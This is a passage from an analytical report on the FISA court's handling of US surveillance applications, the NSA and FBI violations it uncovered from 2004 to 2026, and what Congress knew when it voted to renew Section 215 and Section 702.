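| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |

"Modified" has a narrower meaning here than in Walton's count. It covers changes to the order itself, such as a shorter duration, a different description of the target or a new duty to report back, but not cases in which the department only added facts. The share of proposals modified in this sense rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 32 percent in 2025. The judges may have become more demanding, or the drafts may have got worse.

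James Boasberg, who served on the court from 2014 to 2021 and was its presiding judge from 2020, defended it at a privacy conference on March 30, 2026. Swift (2026) reported in *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* that he denied it was a rubber stamp and said the judges required changes to about 20 percent of applications before approving them. For example, he would ask how the agency knew that the target would be using a computer "as opposed to his wife". The 20 percent figure fits 2024 and 2023, when the court modified 78 of 363 requests according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, but it is now too low.

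The court rarely refuses an application outright. In 2017 it denied 26 applications in full and 50 in part. The Washington Times (2018) compared this with 21 rejections in all the court's earlier history. Much of the increase probably comes from a new way of counting, because the statistics for most of those earlier years left out abandoned drafts.

In January 2025 a judge refused to let the government use a surveillance technique in a way that did not meet FISA's requirements, according to a redacted opinion that ODNI (2025) released. That February, the court rejected a government plan to use Section 702 against drug trafficking, as ODNI disclosed the following year. The court approved the plan seven weeks later, so a tally of final outcomes would show only the approval.

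The number of applications changed most, falling from 1,752 in 2016 to 352 in 2024. A much stricter court could cause such a drop, as in the example above. But the Justice Department may also have grown more cautious after its inspector general exposed errors in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Or the agencies may be relying more on other powers, such as Section 702, which had about 350,000 targets in 2025, up from 292,000 a year earlier. No judge reviews these targets individually. The approval rate, however one calculates it, covers a small and shrinking part of the surveillance that the court permits.

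### Why new legal questions are different

In most applications the law is settled, and the judge only decides whether the facts meet the legal standard. If the judge wrongly approves an application, the government wiretaps someone it shouldn't. A mistake about a new legal question does more damage, because the ruling guides later cases and can give the government access to millions of people's records, as the court's secret approval of bulk collection did.

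A judge who hears only the government is also more likely to make that kind of mistake. The judges and their staff know settled law, but on a new question they need someone to find the precedent or the reading of the statute that hurts the government's case. John Yoo's opinion on the NSA's warrantless program left out *Youngstown*, which an opposing lawyer would surely have raised. If the government wins in the FISA court, there is normally no opposing party to appeal. The court of review first met in 2002, to hear the government's appeal against limits that the FISA court had set. Twelve lawyers attended for the government and none for the other side. One judge remarked that, from the transcript, the government's adversary would seem to be the FISA court itself.

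Clarke's defense is less convincing for these cases. It assumes that the government knows the standard, but a new question doesn't have one yet. He replies that such questions are rare, and quotes Carr's estimate that they come up "once in a very great while". But Carr also said that several times in his six years on the court, it would have benefited from hearing a challenge to the government's legal arguments. James Robertson, who resigned from the court in 2005 in protest at Bush's decision to bypass it, said that "judging is choosing between adversaries" and that the FISA court was approving instead.

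One-sided hearings also leave the facts untested, but adding a lawyer would not fix that as easily. John Cline, one of the first outside advisers, told Chin that the court has to take the government's account "pretty much at face value", with or without an adviser, because neither the court nor the adviser can investigate. Other advisers disagreed and thought an experienced lawyer could at least spot where to push for more. Four judges approved the surveillance of Page, and its errors came to light only because the inspector general had access to the FBI's files.

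### The outside advisers

After Snowden's disclosures, some members of Congress wanted a permanent advocate to argue for privacy in the FISA court. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 created something weaker, a panel of at least five part-time advisers called amici curiae (friends of the court), mostly lawyers with security clearances. A judge must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds an appointment "not appropriate". Judges may appoint one in any other case.

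The two FISA courts seldom appointed amici. They made 19 appointments from 2015 through 2020, including none in 2017, while the lower court received more than 7,000 applications. Most of those applications were routine, so the low number is partly what Congress intended. But judges also read the exception that let them decline to appoint an amicus broadly. In June 2015 Judge Dennis Saylor accepted that a question about the new act was significant and probably novel, but declined to appoint anyone because he thought the answer was obvious. An answer can look obvious when a judge has heard only one side. Cline, one of the designated amici, resigned in December 2017 without having received a case.

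The advisers who did get cases worked under odd restrictions. Amy Jeffress, appointed for the Section 702 review in 2015, had to argue that the FBI's new privacy rules differed from a version the court had approved in 2011, but she could not see that version. At first she could read classified papers only in a Justice Department conference room that closed at 5 p.m. Working conditions have since improved, but the court decides which documents advisers see and whether they may consult one another, and they cannot appeal. Advisers also disagree about their role. Two told Chin they were there to defend Americans' privacy, while another saw the job as more like that of a law clerk helping the judge find the right answer.

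The advisers appear to have had little effect on the court's rulings. In a study Chin cites, Faiza Patel and Raya Koreh read the declassified record and found only one case with an adviser in which the court imposed even a modest procedural remedy. That record is thin, since the public could read the advisers' briefs in just six of 13 known cases. The prospect of an adviser may have had more effect than the advice. Seven times from 2017 through 2020, the government withdrew or changed an application after the court said it was considering appointing an adviser. Perhaps the government expected to lose the argument, though it may have pursued the same target by other means. The opponents had mainly feared that advisers would slow down urgent surveillance, but that has not happened. James Baker, who had since served as the FBI's top lawyer, told Chin that he had seen no substantial interference.

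The court was also inconsistent in appointing advisers for its Section 702 reviews, where the stakes are highest. It appointed them in 2015 and 2018 but not in 2016, 2017 or 2019. In April 2024 Congress made an adviser the default for every such review, unless the court finds that the appointment is not appropriate or would probably cause undue delay. Delay is a poor excuse in these cases, because the reviews already take so long that Baker thought an extra 30 days would do no substantial harm. In 2024 the FISA courts made seven appointments of five people and used neither exception.

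The 2024 law also gave some congressional leaders access to the court. One of them was Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, who told The Record, "I'd like to see and touch something we've spent so much time talking about."

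## What the FISA court did when it learned it had been misled

The FISA court relied partly on false descriptions when it approved its largest surveillance programs. It usually learned they were false from the government itself, often years later. The judges could then end the collection by refusing to renew it, a power few briefed legislators had.

### The bulk collection orders of 2004 and 2006

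After the Justice Department forced the NSA to stop collecting internet metadata in bulk in March 2004, the government took the program to Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, the FISA court's presiding judge. It asked for a "pen register" order, which normally lets investigators record whom a suspect contacts but not what they say, and wanted to use it to record the contacts of vast numbers of people. In an 87-page opinion quoted by Lawfare, Kollar-Kotelly wrote that this was "a much broader type of collection" than in earlier applications. According to Georgetown Law, she also acknowledged that the volume was "enormous" and that the collection would include data about Americans whom the FBI was not investigating.

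Kollar-Kotelly approved the application on July 14, 2004. Judge John Bates later recounted the program's history in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion*, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Bates, J.) (July 2010)* dates to July 2010. The government had argued that the court could only check whether the application contained the words the law required. Kollar-Kotelly was not persuaded, but she did not have to settle the point because the government had explained its reasons anyway. She accepted that all the data was relevant to terrorism investigations because the NSA needed all of it to find the few messages that mattered.

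In return, she set limits. The NSA could collect only certain categories of metadata. Analysts could search the data only by starting from an account for which they had a "reasonable articulable suspicion" of a link to a listed terrorist group. Before the NSA gave another agency information about an American, a designated official had to decide that the information related to counterterrorism and was necessary to understand the intelligence.

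On May 24, 2006, the court approved a similar program for phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covers business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Phone companies sent the NSA their call records every day, and analysts had to meet the same standard of suspicion before searching them. The government had to seek renewal about every 90 days, and many judges granted it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. No judge wrote a full opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed the program until August 2013, after Snowden had exposed it.

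These limits mattered more than they would in an ordinary case because the judges had dropped the usual requirement that the government have a reason to suspect someone before collecting their records. The remaining protections were rules about how the NSA used the records afterward, and only the NSA could see whether it was following them.

The NSA broke the 2004 order before it first came up for renewal. It reported this to Kollar-Kotelly and blamed "poor management" rather than bad faith. She asked whether the agency had also collected any kind of data she had not approved. The deputy secretary of defense replied that, according to the NSA's director, it had not. This was untrue, but the court did not find out for about five years. Kollar-Kotelly renewed the parts of the program that the violation had not affected and required the NSA's lawyers to inspect a sample of the data at least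 twice every 90 days.

### Walton and the phone records

On January 15, 2009, the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been misusing the phone records. Every day since the program began, the agency had compared incoming records with an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. It had told the court that it checked numbers against the legal standard before adding them, but only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had passed that check. The NSA had first given the false description in August 2006 and repeated it in every report since.

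Reggie Walton, the judge handling the case, asked who in the executive branch had known. In his January order (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009), he raised the possibility of contempt proceedings or a referral to investigators. The Department of Justice (2009) admitted that the descriptions were inaccurate and that the court had not authorized this use of the list, but argued that he should leave the collection order unchanged.

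The NSA explained that some of its staff thought the restrictions applied only to "archived" records, not to newly arrived ones. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of March 2, Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity", because it would let the NSA avoid the rule by choosing when to archive. By then he knew of other violations. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the records using 2,373 unchecked foreign numbers without realizing they were searching that database. The NSA retrained its analysts and changed the software, but two analysts later used another 280 unchecked numbers. In February 2009, the agency discovered a second automated tool that had been breaking the rules since 2006.

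Walton concluded that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". The government cited the program's results, 275 reports to the FBI that had led to three preliminary investigations, but he replied that merely opening such an investigation did not seem very significant.

Even so, the judge let the NSA keep collecting everyone's records. The government insisted that the records were vital, and the court had already found the program lawful if the NSA followed the rules. But he barred analysts from searching them without the court's approval in each case, except to prevent an imminent threat to life. The NSA also had to review the whole system and prove that its repairs worked. The court restored normal searching that September. The same month, the NSA reported several more violations, according to Homan and Kincaid (2014).

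### The internet program stops and restarts

Walton asked whether the internet metadata program had similar problems, and its problems turned out to be worse. The NSA had put search results in a database where about 47 analysts from the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center could read information about Americans. Its own analysts had routinely sent such information to other agencies. Kollar-Kotelly's order required an official to approve each release, but Bates wrote that this rule "was simply ignored" and found no record that anyone had made the required judgment before Walton demanded weekly reports.

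The NSA then reviewed the whole program, and the government assured Walton that it had only ever collected authorized metadata. Soon afterward, the agency's lawyers discovered that it had been collecting unauthorized kinds of data since 2004. Nearly every record contained some of this data. Neither the review nor years of twice-a-quarter inspections had caught the problem.

When the program came up for renewal in late 2009, Walton expressed concern about the government's draft. The government didn't file a final application, and the program lapsed. This was the court's most forceful response to any of these violations, but it would not have counted as a denial in the statistics of the time.

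In July 2010, Bates let the NSA restart the program and collect more types of data than before, despite what he called "longstanding and pervasive violations" of the earlier orders (quoted by WRAL TechWire). He also removed the limit on how many analysts could search the data and replaced the weekly reports with monthly ones.

But Bates refused to let the NSA use some of the data it had already collected illegally. FISA makes it a crime to use information that a person knows, or has reason to know, came from unauthorized surveillance, and Bates held that he had no power to permit it. His 117-page opinion examined the program closely, so his approval was closer to an informed decision than to acquiescence. It also took considerable trust in an agency whose internal oversight he had just described as ineffective. The NSA ended the program in 2011.

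### Bundled messages in 2011

The next disclosure concerned "upstream" collection under Section 702, in which the NSA takes messages from the cables that carry internet traffic. In May 2011, the government told Bates that the NSA was sometimes collecting bundles of messages. One message in the bundle involved a foreign target, but the others could be private messages between Americans. The NSA had been doing this for about three years under procedures the court had approved without knowing about the bundles.

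Bates spent much of the summer trying to find out how many Americans' messages were involved. In his opinion of October 3, 2011, he wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about a major collection program. He ruled that the NSA's procedures for handling the bundles violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

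In this case, the court's threat to stop the collection produced a real change within a few weeks. Facing the usual 30-day deadline, the government agreed to separate the riskiest bundles from the rest and to delete upstream data sooner, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the amended procedures that November. Bates had also warned that using illegally collected messages could be a crime, and the NSA later deleted the older upstream data.

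### Searches for Americans' messages

The 2011 rules allowed NSA analysts to search some Section 702 data for information about particular Americans, but prohibited such searches of upstream data. In October 2016, as the court was about to rule on the yearly renewal, the government disclosed that analysts had been breaking this rule much more often than it had reported. Emptywheel traces the problem back to at least 2013.

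Rosemary Collyer, then the presiding judge, put off her decision and gave the government more time to find a solution. The NSA gave up "about" collection, the gathering of messages that mentioned a target's email address or phone number even if the target had not sent or received them. Collyer approved the revised program in April 2017 and criticized the NSA for an institutional "lack of candor". But the new rules also let analysts search the remaining upstream data for information about Americans. Emptywheel objects that she was approving searches that analysts had already been running without permission. The objection is fair, although the collection was by then narrower and less likely to contain messages between Americans.

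The court next turned to the FBI, which in March 2017 had run more than 70,000 searches connected to security checks on people who needed access to its buildings, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations* on Kris Yotam's wiki. James Boasberg ruled in October 2018 that the FBI's search procedures were inadequate, and the court of review mostly upheld him the next year. The FBI then agreed to record why it was searching for an American before reading the messages it found. The record-keeping did not solve the problem quickly. The Justice Department later identified more than 278,000 improper searches, and the worst period was late 2020 and early 2021.

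The FBI's reported compliance has since improved. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) reported that 0.9 percent of the FBI searches in the latest reviews had broken the main rule, down from 4.2 percent in the reviews the court had described in April 2024. The ODNI's *Section 702 By The Numbers* (2026) put compliance at 98.9 percent.

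These rates leave out searches that the FBI did not recognize as searches. One of its tools let users list the people who had been in contact with a foreign target, pick one and read that person's messages. In 2024 the court ordered the government to find out whether this counted as a search for that person. The Justice Department concluded in February 2025 that it did, but had no historical data to check how many of these searches were legal. The FBI turned the tool off. In March the court renewed Section 702 for another year and ordered further reports on several other problems.

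### The unpublished ruling of March 2026

Filter tools came up again a year later. On March 17, 2026, the court renewed Section 702 in a classified opinion. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) summarized a *New York Times* report that the judge had ordered agencies to redesign their filter tools. By that account, filtering the results of a search on a foreigner to show only one American's messages counts as a search for the American, so stricter rules apply. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the *Times* report, wrote that the Justice Department had decided to appeal.

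Outsiders cannot check any of this because the government has not released the opinion. On April 30, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee wrote that they expected it to be published within 15 days (Sen. Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, 2026). The legal deadline for declassifying it passed in September (Baratta, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, 2026). Laperruque accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct (*Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, 2026). On November 24, the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain the opinion.

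The delay is unusually important because Section 702 expired on June 12. The law's transition rules allow collection to continue until the court's approval runs out, up to a year after it was issued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The program therefore depends on a ruling that the public cannot read, from a judge who reportedly found that the agencies were breaking the rules.

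### Report, rebuke, new rules, renewal

Most of these cases went through the same steps.

| Case | What the government reported | Judge's criticism | New rules | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records, 2009 | Unchecked numbers on the alert list since 2006 | Safeguards "never functioned effectively" | Court approval for searches; system review | Collection continued; normal searches resumed in September |
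| Internet metadata, 2009–10 | Unauthorized data in nearly every record since 2004 | NSA's own oversight had failed | No use of some old data; more training | Program lapsed, then restarted and grew |
| Upstream bundles, 2011 | Americans' messages collected for about three years | Procedures broke the law and the Constitution | Separate storage; earlier deletion | Approved within two months |
| Upstream searches, 2016–17 | Banned searches since at least 2013 | "Lack of candor" | No more "about" collection | Approved, with the searches now allowed |
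| FBI searches, 2018–19 | Tens of thousands of improper searches | Search procedures inadequate | Written reasons for searches | Approved |
| FBI filter tool, 2025 | Searches the FBI had not treated as searches | Little direct criticism | Tool off; notice to the court before any return | Approved |
| Filter tools, 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Redesign of the tools, according to press reports | Approved until March 2027 |

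### Why the court has to take the agency's word

The court's staff lawyers can question a description of a computer system, but they cannot inspect the system themselves. Walton wrote in 2009 that for a program this large, the court "must rely heavily on the government to monitor" it. Information about a violation usually passes from engineers or analysts to the agency's lawyers, then to the Justice Department and then to a judge, so if the lawyers misunderstand the engineers, the judge will be misinformed.

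The number of violations reported to the court also depends on how hard the government looks for them. The Justice Department's inspector general found that reviews of the FBI's searches turned up no significant problems for several years after 2008, then began to find them around 2016. This may be because the searches got worse, the reviewers got better at spotting bad ones, or both.

Reporting can break down without anyone intending it. In August 2024 the NSA began moving to a new system for reporting possible violations, such as a target who turned out to be in the United States. It filed 63 late notices in the three months before September, and 889 in the three months after. In another case, a coding error in a 2020 software update stopped an FBI system from deleting some old emails and chats. The bureau kept more than 72 million items for too long, and its staff opened about 130,000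 of them.

The law also gives officials a reason not to look too closely, because using illegally collected data is a crime only if they know, or have reason to know, that it was collected illegally. Emptywheel notes in *John Bates' TWO Wiretapping Warnings* that in 2011, a year after Bates had explained this part of the law, the government agreed to count only a small fraction of the Americans' messages in its upstream collection. That doesn't prove the government was trying to avoid learning the full number.

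Judges face a similar problem when they consider punishment, because an agency that expects contempt proceedings whenever it admits wrongdoing may admit it less often. This may be why Walton raised the possibility of such proceedings in January 2009 but ordered no penalties in March. The drawback is that, as far as the public record shows, nobody at the NSA faced serious consequences for years of false reports.

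### Did anyone understand the system?

The NSA's main defense in 2009 was that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the phone records system. This defense has some merit. The NSA's staff had developed the alert list before the court had any role in the program. The NSA lawyer who drafted the first false report asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true", and nobody corrected him. Someone planning to deceive a judge is unlikely to have asked for that check. In a 2013 statement reposted on the blog cleozechender (2013), the Director of National Intelligence also attributed the errors to a lack of "shared understanding" within the NSA and called the misstatements unintentional.

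Walton accepted that people at the NSA had been confused, but didn't think this excused the agency. If nobody understood the system, nobody could truthfully assure the court that it followed the rules, yet an NSA witness had vouched for the first report at a hearing in August 2006. Walton also noticed that the NSA's lawyers had approved the use of unchecked numbers because the agency did the same with its other collections. If so, the problem came from a decision to treat the phone records like any other data, not from misunderstanding a word.

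His criticism is more convincing than the NSA's defense. Complexity explains why some analysts did not know which database they were searching, but not why the agency ignored the rule on sharing Americans' information. Following that rule required a decision by an official and no engineering knowledge. The false reports count as evasion whether or not anyone meant to mislead the court, because they kept the judges from learning what the NSA was doing.

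### A deceived court, a reluctant one, or one that corrects mistakes

The best evidence that the government deceived the court comes from the years before each disclosure. Judges renewed the phone program for more than two years based on false reports. Kollar-Kotelly asked a direct question about the internet program and got a false answer. After 2009, the judges are harder to see simply as victims, because they knew the NSA's descriptions could be badly wrong.

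Walton's 2009 order supports the view that the court was reluctant to use its power. He no longer trusted the NSA to follow the rules and doubted the value of the results he had seen, but he let it keep collecting the phone records of people nobody suspected. Bates allowed the internet program to return and grow, and Collyer approved a kind of search the NSA had been doing illegally. Judges tended to give way when the government said a program was vital, a claim they had little means of testing.

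There is also a good argument that the system worked. In the cases from 2009 to 2025, the judges learned of the violations from the government's own reports. The court then restricted searches of the phone records for months, let the internet program lapse, and pressed the NSA into abandoning "about" collection. It also refused to approve illegal collection after the fact. In one early incident, the government blamed a typing error for two months of unauthorized internet collection and asked the court to legalize it. The court declined, and the NSA removed the data. The argument is weaker because the corrections took so long and similar problems often followed.

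The NSA evaded the court's oversight of the phone program until January 2009. Walton then scrutinized the program seriously, so he did not acquiesce, even if he was too lenient. Acquiescence better describes the court's conduct in the years after it restored normal searching, when judges kept renewing the program without fully explaining why the law allowed it. Some of them may have questioned it closely in hearings that are still secret.

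This pattern continued under Bush, Obama and Trump, so who was president explains little of it. The judges' choice of remedies explains more. They demanded training, software changes, internal audits and more frequent reports, nearly all of which relied on the agencies to check themselves. None of the published rulings sent an independent engineer into the NSA or the FBI to check whether the government's next description matched what its computers were doing.

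## What the rest of Congress knew when it voted on surveillance powers

Congress extended Section 215 of the Patriot Act in 2010 and 2011, while FISA court judges were relying on it to keep renewing the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. After Snowden exposed the program in June 2013, the Obama administration cited those votes as evidence that Congress as a whole had approved it. That claim depends on what ordinary members could have learned about the program before voting.

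### The paper in the secure room

Members of the intelligence and judiciary committees in each chamber had the best chance to know what they were voting on. By December 2008 the Justice Department had sent all four committees the original application for the phone records and the court's order approving it. In September 2009 Silvestre Reyes, who chaired the House intelligence committee, asked for a document he could show to other members. On December 14 the Department of Justice (2009) sent him a five-page classified paper. Ronald Weich, who signed the covering letter, agreed that all members should have access to information about the program when considering whether to renew the law.

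Anyone who read the paper would have learned the main fact, that the court's orders covered "substantially all of the telephone calls" the companies handled, including calls within the United States. But members could read it only in a secure room in the committee's offices, with committee staff present throughout. They could not copy the paper or take their notes away, and their personal staff could not see it. Executive branch officials would be nearby to answer questions only at set times.

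The paper also described the program's problems much more mildly than Judge Walton had. Officials wrote of "technical compliance problems and human implementation errors" and stressed that nobody had found bad faith. The released version contains nothing as blunt as Walton's finding, nine months earlier, that the safeguards had never worked.

Members seem to have been invited to read the paper only about a day before they voted, although the House committee had received it ten weeks earlier. The administration later cited invitation letters dated February 23, 2010, for the Senate and February 24 for the House. The Senate approved the extension by voice vote on February 24, and the House passed it 315 to 97 the next day.

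Members could not take the issue to voters either. Three members of the House Judiciary Committee had asked the department to tell the public more about how it used Section 215. Weich refused in letters dated December 17, 2009, according to the Benton Institute. He had sent Reyes the classified paper three days earlier.

### The letter the House committee kept

On February 2, 2011, the Department of Justice (2011) sent both intelligence committees an updated paper, again asking them to show it to all members under the same reading rules. The Senate committee's leaders told their colleagues about it within a week. The House committee, by then under Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican, never passed it on.

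This came out only in August 2013. emptywheel's *Administration's Own White Paper Backs Claim Mike Rogers Did Not Share Dragnet* (2013) pointed out that the administration's account listed a House invitation for 2010 but none for 2011. Justin Amash, another Michigan Republican, then said in a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Rep. Justin Amash* that the committee had confirmed to him that it did not share the 2011 paper. More than 90 new members had entered the House in January 2011, too late to see the first paper. Many of them voted that May, when the House extended Section 215 for four years by 250 to 153. Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat first elected in 1998, had not known about the 2011 paper either, according to IVN's *Justin Amash Claims Documents Were Withheld on NSA Programs* (2013).

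| Who | Before the February 2010 vote | Before the May 2011 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and judiciary committees | Court orders and briefings | Court orders and briefings |
| Other senators | Classified paper, about a day ahead | Updated paper, about three months ahead |
| Other House members already serving in 2010 | Classified paper, about a day ahead | Briefings on request, no paper |
| House members first elected in 2010 | Not in office | Briefings on request, no paper |

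Rogers's spokeswoman said that he held classified briefings before the vote, where any member could ask questions. That is a fair point, but new members had no particular reason to ask whether a law about business records covered everyone's phone calls. For them the program was what the legal scholar David Pozen calls a deep secret, one that outsiders don't know exists.

Common Dreams (2013) reported that critics took the episode as a sign that the committee had grown too close to the NSA. It is odd evidence of capture, though, because the committee was more secretive than the executive branch, which had asked it to share the paper. Rogers may have wanted an easy vote or feared a leak from a large group of newcomers, but neither motive appears in the public record.

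The members of the four committees have less of an excuse. Jim Sensenbrenner, who introduced the Patriot Act in 2001, wrote in June 2013 that he was "extremely troubled" by how the FBI had interpreted it. Yet he sat on the House Judiciary Committee, which had received the court's orders. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, had little sympathy for senators who said they had not known about the program, because they could have attended many meetings about it. His argument is reasonable for senators but doesn't apply to most House members.

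### Whether a secret interpretation can have Congress's approval

The administration relied on an ordinary rule for reading statutes. When Congress re-enacts a law without changing it, courts presume that it accepts the interpretation already in force, as long as it knows what that interpretation is.

Judge Claire Eagan of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court applied this rule to bulk collection in an August 2013 opinion. She reasoned that the executive branch had offered the facts to Congress and that the court did not need to ask how many of the 535 members had accepted. But in 2011 the House intelligence committee had not passed the offer on to the rest of the House.

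The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, rejected the argument in January 2014. It warned that applying the rule to a secret program would "undermine the public's ability to know what the law is" and to hold representatives accountable for their votes (quoted in Techdirt, 2014). A later PCLOB report notes that two of the board's five members did not join its legal analysis.

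In the most important ruling, *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit Court of Appeals held that Section 215 had never authorized bulk collection, and that Congress could not have ratified a program that many of its members and the entire public did not know about. The Ninth Circuit agreed about the statute in *United States v. Moalin* (2020), ruling that the government had to show that records were relevant to a particular investigation before collecting them. The case concerned four Somali immigrants convicted over $10,900 sent to a terrorist group. Officials had publicly presented it as a success for the phone program, but the judges found that impression inconsistent with the classified record.

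The appeals court in *ACLU v. Clapper* was clearly right about 2011. The 2010 vote is a closer case, because every member could in principle have read the paper. Even so, the usual presumption makes sense for published rulings because lawyers, reporters and constituents can bring them to a legislator's attention, which they could not do here.

### Warnings in code

Two Democrats on the Senate intelligence committee, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado, tried to alert their colleagues to the government's secret interpretation of the Patriot Act without revealing it. On May 26, 2011, the day of the final votes, Wyden told the Senate that when Americans discovered how their government had interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". Udall gave a similar warning. The Senate passed the extension 72 to 23. Both men voted against it.

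The charge of acquiescence is stronger against the senators who heard this speech and voted yes without reading the paper, though no public record shows how many did so. A new House member who heard the speech would not have had access to the paper.

Official explanations did not help much. In a letter to senators reported by the Utah radio station KPCW, Weich described extensive oversight and said the FISA court had to find the records relevant to an authorized investigation. Few readers would have guessed that the court considered everyone's phone records relevant.

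Wyden and Udall had more success in private. They said in 2013 that they had spent much of 2011 pressing officials to prove that the bulk collection of internet metadata was useful. According to them, the officials could not, and the NSA ended the program in 2011. Two persistent members with access to the facts may have achieved more than the two renewal votes did.

### Clapper's answer

On March 12, 2013, at a public hearing of the Senate intelligence committee, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper answered, "No, sir," then added, "not wittingly". The answer was false. Wyden had sent Clapper the question a day earlier and later gave Clapper's office a chance to correct the answer, but it did not.

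Clapper gave two explanations for his answer after Snowden's disclosures that June, and they are hard to reconcile. He first told NBC that he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could, which suggests that he was protecting a secret. Later that month he apologized to the committee for a "clearly erroneous" answer and said he had not thought of Section 215.

Clapper misled the public and any legislator who had not read the classified papers. He did not deceive Wyden or the committee's leaders, who had known about the phone records for years. In this report's terms, he did not evade the committee, but he helped keep the rest of Congress from learning what the NSA was doing.

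Neither the committee's leaders, Dianne Feinstein and Saxby Chambliss, nor Wyden corrected Clapper in public. Doing so would have revealed the program. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say on the floor, but a senator who used that protection could have lost access to classified information. The committee could more safely have insisted that Clapper withdraw the answer and offer to discuss the subject in a closed session. No request for a correction from anyone besides Wyden's office has become public. The committee acquiesced to the false statement for almost three months, until a leak revealed the truth.

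### Total Information Awareness

Ten years earlier, Congress had handled a surveillance project in nearly the opposite way. The Pentagon's research agency had openly started Total Information Awareness in 2002 under John Poindexter, a former national security adviser to Reagan and a central figure in the Iran-Contra affair. That November, press reports of plans to search vast collections of personal records for terrorists prompted a public outcry. In February 2003 Congress restricted the project and demanded a report on it. That September it cut off the project's funding and closed Poindexter's office.

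The law that ended the project made an exception in a classified annex, which allowed work to continue on certain tools for analyzing foreign intelligence, for use abroad or against foreigners. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the project's main components had moved to a research group at the NSA's headquarters under new code names. When Wyden asked about this at a public hearing, Michael Hayden offered to answer in a closed session.

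The exception was in the bill, so no agency had to deceive Congress for this to happen. The legislators who negotiated the annex presumably understood and approved of what it protected. Other members could have asked to read it, but the public debate led them to think the matter was settled. Publicity ended the project's office and its most alarming ambitions, but Congress allowed part of the research to continue.

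### Votes after Snowden

In July 2013, seven weeks after the first of Snowden's disclosures, Amash and John Conyers, a Michigan Democrat, proposed to end bulk phone collection by cutting off its funding. The House easily passed a milder amendment, which Jerrold Nadler of New York dismissed in the Congressional Record (2013) as a restatement of existing bans that had nothing to do with the phone records. The Amash-Conyers amendment failed 205 to 217, with Rogers and Dutch Ruppersberger, the intelligence committee's senior Democrat, voting against it.

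Section 215 was due to expire again on June 1, 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* pointed out that renewing it unchanged could have counted as real ratification, because by then everyone knew what the law allowed the NSA to do. Instead Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, by 338 to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. The bill described in the House Judiciary Committee's *04.30.15 Markup Transcript* (2015) banned bulk collection of business records under Section 215 and closed off two other laws that might have been used instead. Once they had to decide openly, most members rejected the program that their earlier votes had supposedly approved, though Richard Burr, who then chaired the Senate intelligence committee, voted against the bill. Bulk collection ended that November.

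Section 702 fared better. Its collection of foreigners' messages is less disputed than whether officials should need a warrant to search those messages for an American's communications. The table shows the votes of the full House and of its intelligence committee's chair and senior minority member.

| House vote | Result | Committee leaders |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013: end bulk phone collection | Failed, 205–217 | Both against |
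| January 2018: replace the bill with one requiring a warrant | Failed, 183–233 | Both against |
| January 2018: renew Section 702 | Passed, 256–164 | Both in favor |
| April 2024: require a warrant for searches | Failed, 212–212 | Both against |
| April 2024: renew Section 702 for two years | Passed, 273–147 | Both in favor |

The House committee's leaders sided with the agencies all five times, though the House was often almost evenly split. The Senate committee's leaders also voted for both renewals.

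This could be informed approval, because the leaders see evidence that other members don't. But the evidence has not always justified their confidence. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the bulk phone program had made a concrete difference. The leaders' position is stronger on Section 702, which the board judged valuable in 2014 and 2023, though a majority in 2023 wanted a court to approve searches of the collected data for information about Americans. It is reasonable to trust the leaders' view that the collection is useful, but less reasonable to trust their view that a warrant requirement would ruin it.

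The 2024 law included 56 changes in response to past abuses, according to CyberScoop. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favors stricter limits, said of their benefits in 2026, "I don't think we know." FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Much of that fall could be due to caution at the FBI rather than the new law, and the figures are less certain because use of the filter tool went uncounted.

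### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 renewal ran until April 20, 2026. President Trump asked for an extension without changes, and Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, agreed. Although his job includes overseeing the president, Cotton deferred to him in unusually direct terms, saying "I support the commander-in-chief on this vital national-security decision," according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Demand for Clean US Spy Law Renewal Splits Top Lawmakers* (2026).

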